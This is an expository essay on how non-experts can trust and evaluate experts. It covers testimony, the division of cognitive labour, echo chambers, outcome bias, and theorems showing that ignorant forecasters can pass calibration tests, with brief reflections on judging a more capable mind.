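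- Pr(K | E) > Pr(K): the assertion makes it likelier that the expert has evidence.
- Pr(P | K) > Pr(P): the existence of that evidence makes P likelier.
- Once B knows whether K is true, learning E does not make P less likely.

Moretti argues that ordinary scientific testimony meets all three.

Hardwig could reply that the astrophysicist's word adds nothing to the evidence astrophysicists as a group already have. That seems true, and it explains why ten experts who all rely on one study add little to the evidence in that study. But Almassi finds a problem within the original view. Experts learn much of what they know from other experts. If testimony were not evidence, they would often have no evidence for what they tell the public, and laypeople who trusted them on the assumption that they had evidence would be mistaken.

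Almassi and Moretti seem to be right about evidence in the ordinary sense. Each of the 99 physicists had evidence for the whole result, though for most of it that evidence was a colleague's word. But the layperson's evidence is only as good as the expert's, which Hardwig considers the more important point.

### Why experts should sometimes work on worse ideas

A layperson who sees experts pursuing incompatible approaches can be wrong to conclude that some of them are incompetent. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates why with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. Everyone agrees that the first is more promising, but if they all choose it, they will fail whenever only the second would have worked.

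In one version of the model, *n* chemists using a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly adding chemists raises the chance of success. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances can be added. The results below are for ten chemists, with *k* = 0.3 and *p* equal to 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second.

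| Chemists on first method | Chemists on second method | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 64% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The tenth chemist on the first method adds only about one percentage point to the group's chances, but would add almost eight by working alone on the second. In general, the best number of chemists for the first method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*, where *N* is the size of the group, which comes to 6.2 here.

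This split can arise without anyone organising it. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten chemists use the first method, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize, while one who switches to the second has a 7.8% chance. A second chemist also gains by switching, but a third would lose, so eight stay with the first method and two use the second. The group's chance of success is then 68%, compared with about 57% if all ten had used the more promising method.

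This result depends on the model's assumptions. If a method needs many workers before it makes any progress, one chemist gains nothing by switching, and the whole group can get stuck on the first method. Kitcher notes that a laboratory director can then help by moving a whole team. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of a project by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes models of this kind behave very differently. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If they can't, splitting up might only give the chemists two rival answers to argue about.

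Still, an outsider who graded each chemist's choice of method separately would give low marks to the people who improve the group's chances. In a real case from geology, geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that continents could not move, but Alexander du Toit was one of the few geologists who kept developing the theory that they do. A judge with all the evidence of the time might reasonably have told du Toit to stop.

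### Arguments that cross several fields

The physicists who wrote the physics paper at least shared a field. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that many practical arguments run through several fields. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, illustrates this with a decision about how to shield a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and nuclear engineers draw the conclusion. Each expert is a layperson in the others' fields, so nobody can check the whole argument.

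Small risks add up in such a chain. If an argument has six steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about a 74% chance, even though each specialist sees a step that is almost certainly fine. Specialists also disagree about what makes an argument good, and may not notice when a fact from a neighbouring field undermines their conclusion.

Asking experts to explain themselves does not solve the problem. In *Are you Serious?*, Millgram (2018) writes that a bright class asked for objections to a philosophical argument will keep finding them until the teacher moves on, but that it takes a lot of experience to tell which ones matter. Similarly, a university dean cannot tell whether a candidate in another field is any good and has to ask the department. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, recounts from Millgram's book that members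 of the department often count the candidate's publications instead of judging the work, which leaves the decision to specialists in the candidate's subfield.

Fields are still connected in some ways. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, points out that scientists in neighbouring disciplines develop simplified shared languages, and that methods such as game theory are useful in many disciplines. People who understand none of the steps in an argument can also sometimes see its practical results. Nguyen trusts aeronautical engineering as a whole because aeroplanes rarely crash. Millgram replies that outsiders do not know which fields deserve the credit. A working reactor suggests that some of physics is sound, but most people do not know which parts the engineers used.

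That reply limits what outsiders can learn about physics, but someone who only wants to know whether the reactor works doesn't need to divide up the credit. Millgram's argument is more worrying when the result comes too late to help, as with a nuclear waste store that must last thousands of years.

### Overrating one's own understanding

Many people do not realise how much they depend on what others understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers, using a method described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's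 explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants.

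*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three studies in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After explaining how a zip works, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. The usual explanation for the lower ratings, that people discover specific gaps when they try to explain something, may therefore be wrong or at least incomplete. Writing out an explanation may make a judge more modest without showing the judge what is missing.

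People may also count something as their own knowledge if they could easily look it up or ask an AI system about it, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. Scientists may not be very different. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that science succeeds despite gaps in individual scientists' understanding, because scientists learn to use what other people understand.

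A patient who overestimates how well they understand the heart is presumably more likely to reject a cardiologist's correct advice, though no one in these experiments had to judge an expert.

### Gaps in training and gaps in capacity

So far the experts have all been human. It is less clear whether people could depend in the same way on a mind whose advantage was mainly raw mental ability.

One apparent difference is that a layperson could usually have trained as an expert, but Hardwig does not rely on this. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, even after long study, but still thinks it rational to believe the theory. No one could train in everything, either. A person who needed ten years for each specialism could master perhaps five in a career, and the reactor's shielding alone draws on three. Most people probably never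 change careers substantially, according to *Resisting the Great Endarkenment*, a reply to Millgram. For a patient who has to decide about surgery this week, it is no direct help that they could once have gone to medical school.

The patient does benefit from other people having trained as cardiologists. Cardiologists can follow one another's reasoning, and Hardwig notes that bias and bad faith matter less among such equals because they will detect them in each other. Much of a layperson's trust in experts depends on this checking. If no amount of training would let a human follow a mind's reasoning, no human could check it this way. Other minds of the same capacity might, but the layperson would need a reason to believe that they did not all make the same mistakes and would report the ones they found.

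Human experts also share many of their clients' interests. Surgeons become patients, aeronautical engineers fly, and both can lose their jobs for bad work. A layperson would have much less reason to defer to a mind with unknown aims and nothing to lose. But the difference lies in interests and institutions, not capacity. A human expert with the wrong incentives presents the same problem, and a far more capable mind might not if its incentives were right.

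The comparison with human experts works best when a large piece of reasoning can be split into small ones. No one could have checked the whole charmed-particle experiment alone, but each part could be checked by someone. A community can therefore check reasoning that is too large for any one member. Computers extend this further, since mathematicians accept some machine-checked proofs that no one has read through. If a more capable mind's decision could be divided in the same way, people might be able to check it, even if that took hundreds of them several years. They would still face Millgram's problem, because each person could approve their own part even though the parts did not fit together.

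Some decisions may be impossible to split into parts that people can check separately. A capable enough mind might weigh thousands of considerations at once, with the importance of each depending on all the others. A person who examined a few of them could not tell whether they supported the decision, and having more people each examine a few would not help much.

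## How a non-expert can recognise an expert

In Plato's *Charmides* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1927), Socrates argues that only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. He is discussing whether there could be a knowledge of knowledge itself, separate from medicine, music or building. If people who had it could find out who knew how to do each task, they could leave the task to those people, and a household or city they ran would make no mistakes. Socrates argues that they could not find this out. Doctors know about health and disease, so to test a doctor one must ask whether the doctor's statements about them are true and the treatments right, and nobody can follow either point without knowing medicine.

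Socrates seems to be right about that particular test, but patients can use other evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. This is harder than Hardwig's case of a patient with one doctor, because a general policy of trusting experts is no help when they disagree. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give
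- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, although a juror, for example, can rarely look them up. The other four are easier to get but also easier to misread.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice who hears two experts argue can rarely check their premises or tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, but can see how well each expert answers the other's objections. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves most unanswered, probably knows the subject better, although a quack with a reply to everything also does well on this test. This evidence gets weaker once experts know that the audience is using it. Quick, fluent answers may come from mastery or from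 coaching, and people will train for a good performance if it pays well, as it does for expert witnesses.

According to Goldman, authorities award credentials to trainees who have mastered the methods those authorities consider fundamental and who accept what they consider the basic facts. A medical school therefore passes on its errors along with its knowledge, and a school of astrology could examine its students just as strictly. American courts have had a similar problem. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its method was generally accepted in its field. Judges can now weigh four criteria, but these still include general acceptance and peer review. Both rely on people in the field, so neither helps if the whole field is mistaken.

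An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap may exist because companies chose to fund analyses of drugs they expected to do well. Even so, because company-funded analyses are rarely unfavourable, a reader learns little from a favourable one and much more from an unfavourable one.

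This kind of evidence helps most when only one expert has something to gain. Guerrero (2016) asks in *Living with Ignorance* what novices should do if all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the novices', and suggests that this is the usual situation. Even experts with nothing to gain can be biased. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices.

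An expert can also be competent and honest but ignore the people who depend on their advice. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, gives the example of public health authorities during the AIDS crisis, who had the right credentials but did not respond to the concerns of the activist group ACT-UP. The activists, most of whom had no scientific training, learned enough to challenge the authorities on technical questions. Hicks also objects to the idea that experts are simply the people with the greatest general reasoning ability, like Sherlock Holmes, and a non-expert who looks for that ability may miss the person who knows the subject.

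### When numbers add nothing

It seems natural to side with the larger group of experts. But Goldman shows that extra supporters can add nothing at all. Suppose a patient thinks that a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong. A doctor then endorses it, and this doctor endorses 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. The odds that the diagnosis is right are now 0.8 to 0.2, so the patient should be 80% confident. If a second doctor agrees, the patient should multiply those odds by

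P(second agrees | first agrees, diagnosis right) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees, diagnosis wrong)

The result depends on how the second doctor came to agree.

| Second doctor | Chance of agreeing if the diagnosis is right | Chance of agreeing if it is wrong | Patient's confidence after both endorse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the patient independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Looks for mistakes in the first doctor's notes | 95% | 60% | 86% |
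| Follows the first doctor in 40% of cases, right or wrong | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Always follows the first doctor | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A follower's agreement with a guru adds no evidence unless the follower is more likely to agree when the guru's diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. This is true even of a follower who often disagrees. A guru with 99 blind followers therefore counts for no more than the guru alone. If two independent doctors, each as good as the guru, reject the diagnosis, the patient should give it only a 20% chance, even though a hundred people support it and two oppose it.

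In practice, it is hard to find out which experts are following others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field have very often learned from the same teachers or colleagues, so independence is a poor default. Nguyen notes that other philosophers have disputed Goldman's argument about counting experts, and adds that a novice can't count experts without knowing who they are, which is what the novice wanted to find out.

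*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that we should give up the search for a solution because it won't reliably lead novices to better justified judgments. That may be right for some fields, but it seems too pessimistic for fields where outsiders can see whether the experts succeed.

### Fields that outsiders can test

Anyone can see whether an axe has hit its target or whether a mechanic has made a car start. Number theory has no such test, and Nguyen admits to being unable to tell a good proof from mechanically generated rubbish. But outsiders can sometimes assess a field like this indirectly, through another field that depends on it. For example, working reactors give them some reason to trust particle physics.

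Nguyen calls a field with neither a test nor such a link a *cognitive island*, where only someone with expertise in the field can recognise an expert. Morality and art are the most likely examples. People who don't understand free jazz cannot tell brilliance from fraud, and no other field depends on jazz critics being right. Other fields may be islands only temporarily, as high finance perhaps was before the mortgage crash.

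The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that nobody can make use of moral experts, since people who can recognise one don't need one, and people who need one can't recognise one. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. Someone who usually reaches the same moral conclusions as a friend, but takes a month over them, can sensibly follow the friend in an emergency. People can even recognise a superior on an island. If an academic adviser keeps producing arguments that a student had not thought of, and the student keeps finding them better than the old ones, the adviser is probably the better thinker. (A skilled manipulator might leave the same impression, so this evidence is weaker than it feels.)

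But people who use their own opinions to choose advisers can choose well only if they are already right more often than wrong. Suppose someone has opinions on many yes-or-no questions and trusts whichever of two advisers agrees with them more often. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and everyone's mistakes are independent.

| | Agreement with the 90% adviser | Agreement with the 30% adviser |
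|---|---|---|
| Judge who is right 60% of the time | 58% | 46% |
| Judge who is right 40% of the time | 42% | 54% |

Over enough questions, the better judge will choose the good adviser and improve greatly, while the worse judge will choose the bad one and go from being right 40% of the time to 30%.

Nguyen calls this trap a *runaway echo chamber*. It can arise when people rely on experts to check their views, use those same views to choose the experts, and have no independent way of discovering a mistake. This can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest, as in the example, where the worse judge asked for advice, compared two advisers over many questions and followed the one who seemed better.

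Even the better judge can tell which adviser is better only because the advisers' mistakes are independent of the judge's own. An adviser who made exactly the same mistakes as this judge would agree with the judge on every question, and would look far better than the adviser who was right 90% of the time.

Trusting everyone equally does not solve the problem either. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which equal trust helped only if more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Even people who choose good advisers may be unable to convince anyone else that they chose well. If conservatives and liberals each use their own moral views to identify moral experts, they will pick different ones, and no expert can settle the dispute between them.

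### How well weak performers judge others

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested whether people who are bad at something can recognise who is good at it. They gave 84 students a grammar test, and some weeks later invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each looked at five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right. The top group's estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, and the bottom group's had 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

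If estimates and scores both follow bell curves, a weak student (correlation 0.37) would identify the better of two tests about 62% of the time, and a strong student (0.66) about 73%. The weak students were poor judges, but better than a coin toss. If five of them voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 72% of the time, nearly as often as one strong student. But weak students may well have the same wrong ideas about grammar, and then a vote would help less.

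The students also rated their own tests again. The top group ranked themselves higher than before, because they had seen that others did worse than they had assumed. The bottom group did not lower their ratings, even though they had seen better answers than their own.

Critics dispute the best-known finding of this research, that the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. An article in Scientific American argues that asking people to rank themselves against others grossly exaggerates the effect. Suppose every student guessed that they were at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points on average, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by only 22.5, although all the students had equally little insight. Kruger and Dunning had considered a simpler objection, that imprecise self-ratings make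 people at both extremes appear to misjudge themselves. They replied that this should affect the top and bottom quarters equally, whereas the bottom quarter misjudged itself by nearly four times as much. But the example shows that imprecise ratings and a general belief in being above average could together produce unequal errors.

The criticism does not apply to the experiment with other students' tests, which did not depend on how anyone ranked themselves. But that experiment was small, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

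Weak judges can sometimes improve quickly. Kruger and Dunning had 140 students attempt ten logic puzzles, then gave half of them a ten-minute lesson in solving such puzzles. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson then correctly judged whether their own answers were right on an average of 9.3 of the ten puzzles, compared with 3.5 for those who had no lesson. But the lesson presumably also taught them to solve the puzzles, so they were no longer weak at the task they were judging.

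In some fields a person can judge well without being able to perform well. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches who understand the game but cannot dunk, and appraisers who value calligraphy they could not produce. In these cases the judge needs the knowledge but not the physical skill, which is the difficult part. It is less clear that this is possible when the difficult part is the thinking.

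### When one person can convince a group

A group can benefit from its most capable member only if the others recognise when that member is right. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, contrast algebra problems, whose answers people can demonstrate to one another, with jury decisions, where the group can only try to reach agreement. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and A. L. Ellis set out four conditions for a demonstrable answer:

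1. The group agrees on a system for finding the answer, such as the rules of algebra.
2. It has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who have not found the answer understand the system well enough to recognise it when someone proposes it.
4. A member who has found it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

If all four conditions hold, one correct member should be enough. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman compressed a piece of rubber from the booster rockets' seals, put it in ice water and showed that it did not spring back. People could see that such a seal could fail in the cold without understanding the physics.

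According to *Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, a group needs only one correct member to solve a puzzle whose answer is obvious once somebody says it. For other problems, groups tend to accept the correct answer only if at least two members have found it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of solving a problem, there is a 76% chance that at least one will solve it, but only a 35% chance that at least two will. More than half of the groups with a correct member would therefore fail to adopt the correct answer.

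Groups seem to find it easier to reject wrong answers than to find the right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working alone, all trying to discover a hidden rule. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at avoiding hypotheses that did not fit the evidence, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. This makes sense because one counterexample is enough to refute a rule, just as one error is enough to reject a proof.

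With clear feedback, groups can outperform the best individual. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people tried to work out which letter stood for which number, and learned after each guess whether it was correct. Groups of three to five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone.

At work, feedback is often slower or less clear, and people may listen to the wrong colleague. Nate Meikle, a management researcher whom Niccum interviewed, says that someone may care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

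### When all the experts are alike

A patient who compares two doctors already knows roughly how doctors train, what they earn and why one might lie. A judge would lack this kind of knowledge if every available expert were a mind of the same unfamiliar kind. Their credentials would have to come from one another, or from people who could test them only on questions that people can answer. The judge would not know which interests to look for, and would learn nothing by comparing the experts if they all had the same interests. Fluent argument would also be hard to interpret, because fluency might not go with understanding in such minds as it usually does in people.

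Agreement among them could be especially misleading. Suppose the judge starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, each expert is right 80% of the time, and the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that they all make exactly the same mistakes. The judge should be about 95% confident in the experts' answer if four of them agree, but only about 90% confident if ten agree. Ten independent experts of this quality would be unanimous only about 11% of the time, so their unanimity suggests that they are not independent. As still more experts agree, the judge's confidence should fall towards 80%, the same as if only one expert had answered.

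A demonstration works regardless of who gives it. Feynman's audience would have learned just as much about the rubber if a stranger had put it in the water. A weaker mind can therefore recognise that an unfamiliar, stronger mind is right when both accept the same rules and the weaker one can see that the answer satisfies them. It can also recognise success in a field whose results outsiders can test, or in a field that a testable one relies on. On a cognitive island, the weaker mind has no such test and can only compare the experts' opinions with its own.

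Even a demonstration requires a judge who understands enough to see that it has succeeded. A lesson may be enough for a judge who only lacks training, but if the judge lacks raw capacity, the demonstration can only work if the expert finds one simple enough for the judge to follow.

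## Judging an agent by its results

A judge who cannot follow an expert's reasoning, or even a simple demonstration, can still look at results. Passengers can see that aeroplanes land safely without knowing any aerodynamics, and an employer can count how many of an analyst's recommendations made money. This seems to refute the pessimist's premise that judging a decision requires following the considerations behind it. Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence.

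But results can replace understanding only if the judge can see how the decisions turned out, has enough of them to rule out luck, and has some reason to think future decisions will be like past ones. Even the first condition is hard to meet. If a man has a heart operation at 55 and lives to 70, the judge can see that he survived, but not how long he would have lived without the operation.

### How many decisions it takes

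Suppose an agent makes yes-or-no decisions and a judge wants to know whether it does better than tossing a coin. The judge sets a pass mark that a coin-tosser would reach only 5% of the time, and wants a genuinely better agent to reach it 90% of the time. The number of decisions this takes is about

*n* = (1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the coin's accuracy of 0.5, *p*₁ is the agent's true accuracy, and 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% and 90%.

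| Agent's true accuracy | Decisions needed | Time at one decision a week |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 1 year |
| 60% | 210 | 4 years |
| 55% | 850 | 16 years |
| 52% | 5,350 | 103 years |

Halving the agent's advantage roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it. An investor who is right 55% of the time could become very rich, but it would take 16 years of results to show that skill, and few clients would wait that long.

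The table's figures also hold only if the judge is testing one agent. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A judge who wants only a 5% chance of passing any of 1,000 guessers would need about 660 decisions from each candidate, instead of 210, to recognise one that is right 60% of the time.

Assessing the risk of rare disasters requires much longer records. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* cases without a failure, the judge can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one disaster in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases if one of them ended in disaster. A surgeon who operates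 300 times a year would need a century to reach 30,000 cases. A computer program might get through that many test cases in a day, but the judge learns little from them unless they resemble the cases the program will handle in use.

Past results can also mislead when the agent chooses which risks to take. In *Calibration*, a survey of research on testing forecasters, Foster and Vohra (2011) point out that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a huge loss. Suppose that each month a fund has a 99% chance of beating the market by 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything. On average the manager adds nothing, yet 55% of such managers would beat the market every month for five years. Sixty good months rule out only failure rates above about 5% a month, so they can't rule out this fund's 1% rate.

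### Good decisions that turn out badly

With so few cases to judge from, people often judge an agent by a single result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people do this even when the result gives no information about the quality of the decision. They gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, such as a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases.

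Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

In another experiment, people rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated taking the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online, showing the good and bad outcomes to different people, and found the bias again.

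Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. Someone judging a more capable agent usually doesn't, and in that case, as Baron and Hershey accept, the outcome is fair evidence about what the agent knew. But a single outcome may be weak evidence. Suppose a surgeon is equally likely to be good, with a 90% success rate, or mediocre, with an 80% success rate. After one successful operation, the chance that the surgeon is good rises only from 50% to 53%. If the operation fails instead, the chance falls to 33%.

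### Forecasters who know nothing

An agent that states probabilities gives the judge more to check than one that only says yes or no. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. The calibration error over *t* days is

*C* = Σ (*ρ*(*p*) − *p*)² × *n*(*p*)/*t*

where *n*(*p*) is the number of days on which the forecaster said *p*, *ρ*(*p*) is the share of those days on which it rained, and the sum covers every *p* that the forecaster used.

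Some experts do badly on this measure. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic predictions made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but these came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and these came true 12% of the time.

Poor calibration counts against a forecaster, but good calibration is only weak evidence of skill. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. It equals the calibration error plus refinement, which is smaller the better the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart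 (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, argue that a forecaster's expertise shows in the refinement.

The person who always says 50% at least has to know that it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version in which the forecaster says either 25% or 75%. The standard here is loose. It should rain on no more than half of the 25% days and on no less than half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps track of two errors:

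- *e* is the share of 25% days that were wet, minus one half, multiplied by the fraction of all days that had a 25% forecast.
- *d* is one half, minus the share of 75% days that were wet, multiplied by the fraction of all days that had a 75% forecast.

If *d* is zero or negative, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if *e* is zero or negative, the forecaster says 25%. When both are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability *d*/(*d* + *e*) and 75% the rest of the time.

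Suppose it has rained on 35 of the 50 days with a 25% forecast and on 20 of the 50 days with a 75% forecast. The error for the 25% forecast, *e*, is then (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.10, and the error for the 75% forecast, *d*, is (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.05. The forecaster should next say 25% with probability 1/3 and 75% with probability 2/3, which favours the forecast with the smaller error. If it rains, a 25% forecast increases *e* and a 75% forecast reduces *d*. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. When each effect is weighted by the size of its error, the two cancel on average, because *e* × *d*/(*d* + *e*) equals *d* × *e*/(*d* + *e*). So no pattern of weather can keep pushing the errors up, and they shrink towards zero as the days pass.

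The forecaster must randomize because a fixed rule could fail every time: the weather could be wet whenever the rule gave a chance of rain below 50% and dry otherwise. With randomization, the theorem holds even if the weather were chosen to make the forecasts fail, as long as that choice could not depend on the day's random draw.

A suspicious judge could also check calibration on particular kinds of day, such as days after rain. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, an ignorant forecaster can still, in the long run, pass any list of such checks that a computer could carry out.

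These forecasts have some value. Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee that people who always take the action that looks best given the forecast will do at least as well in the long run as if they had taken any one action every day. But a client could get the same guarantee from a short program that knows nothing about the weather, so the guarantee doesn't justify hiring a meteorologist.

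### Why other tests fail too

The problem is not peculiar to calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets certain conditions. In full, the assumptions are:

- The test covers one forecaster and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- It passes or fails the forecaster after a fixed number of days.
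- A forecaster who gives the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test, can randomise, and has unlimited computing power.

Under these assumptions, there is a random strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing, and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather.

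1. Suppose Nature has to go first and announce how it will choose the weather, which may involve a lottery over all possible sequences.
2. Any such lottery determines the probability of rain each day, given the weather so far. The forecaster can calculate these probabilities and announce them.
3. Those forecasts are true, so by the third assumption the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
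4. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem says that a player who can guarantee a result by going second can also guarantee it by going first, with a suitable lottery. So one lottery over forecasts passes with the same probability whatever Nature does.

The minimax theorem applies because the deadline is fixed. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. Foster and Vohra point out that such a mixture meets the conditions if each test in it does.

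Some tests of forecasters can be very easy to cheat. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) considers a judge who passes anyone who gave the actual weather a higher probability than a benchmark did. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days, and a benchmark that treats each day as a coin toss gives each sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A cheat can pick one sequence at random, give it zero probability and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. The cheat then passes unless the chosen sequence occurs, which means passing 99.9% of the time. The judge could require forecasters to beat the benchmark by more, but would then fail true experts whenever the true probabilities were close to the benchmark's.

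### How a judge can catch a cheat

Sandroni's theorem requires the test to pass true experts in every possible world. A judge who can rule out some worlds in advance may be able to do better, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) found cases where this works. Pomatto showed that, in general, a set of theories is testable if and only if the judge can average them, with suitable weights, into a forecast that is very different from every theory in the set.

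For example, suppose the judge knows that a coin's bias never changes but not what it is. The forecaster has to name the bias in advance, and passes if the share of heads in 10,000 tosses is within one percentage point of that number. A forecaster who knows the bias will pass at least 95% of the time, while one who has to guess will pass at most about 2% of the time, averaged over all possible biases, whatever the guess. If the judge had to allow for a bias that changed from toss to toss, they could not hold the forecaster to a single number and the test would not work.

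Other versions require less of the judge. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2010), Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues let the expert keep learning but require a date by which the expert will be able to make a sharp prediction. The economist Colin Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the judge has prior beliefs about which worlds are likely and accepts a chance of failing a true expert that is small according to those beliefs.

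In all these versions, the judge still has to know something about the subject. A judge who rules out a correct theory will fail the expert who holds it, as a panel of geologists in the 1930s might have failed du Toit by ruling out moving continents.

Comparing experts requires less knowledge. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, suggest looking at the occasions when one expert says 40% and another says 30%. The event cannot happen both 40% and 30% of the time on the same occasions, so if the experts keep disagreeing this way, at least one of them must fail. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert always passes this test in the long run, while a false expert tested alongside a true one fails in all but a small set of possible worlds (small in a technical sense). If one of the two figures is right, it takes about 190 such occasions to tell which, by the standards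 of the table above.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, compare experts by the probability their forecasts gave to the actual outcomes. They also explain why Sandroni's theorem does not apply when an ignorant forecaster is compared with an informed rival. The proof lets the ignorant forecaster treat Nature's lottery as the truth, but the rival knows which law the lottery picked.

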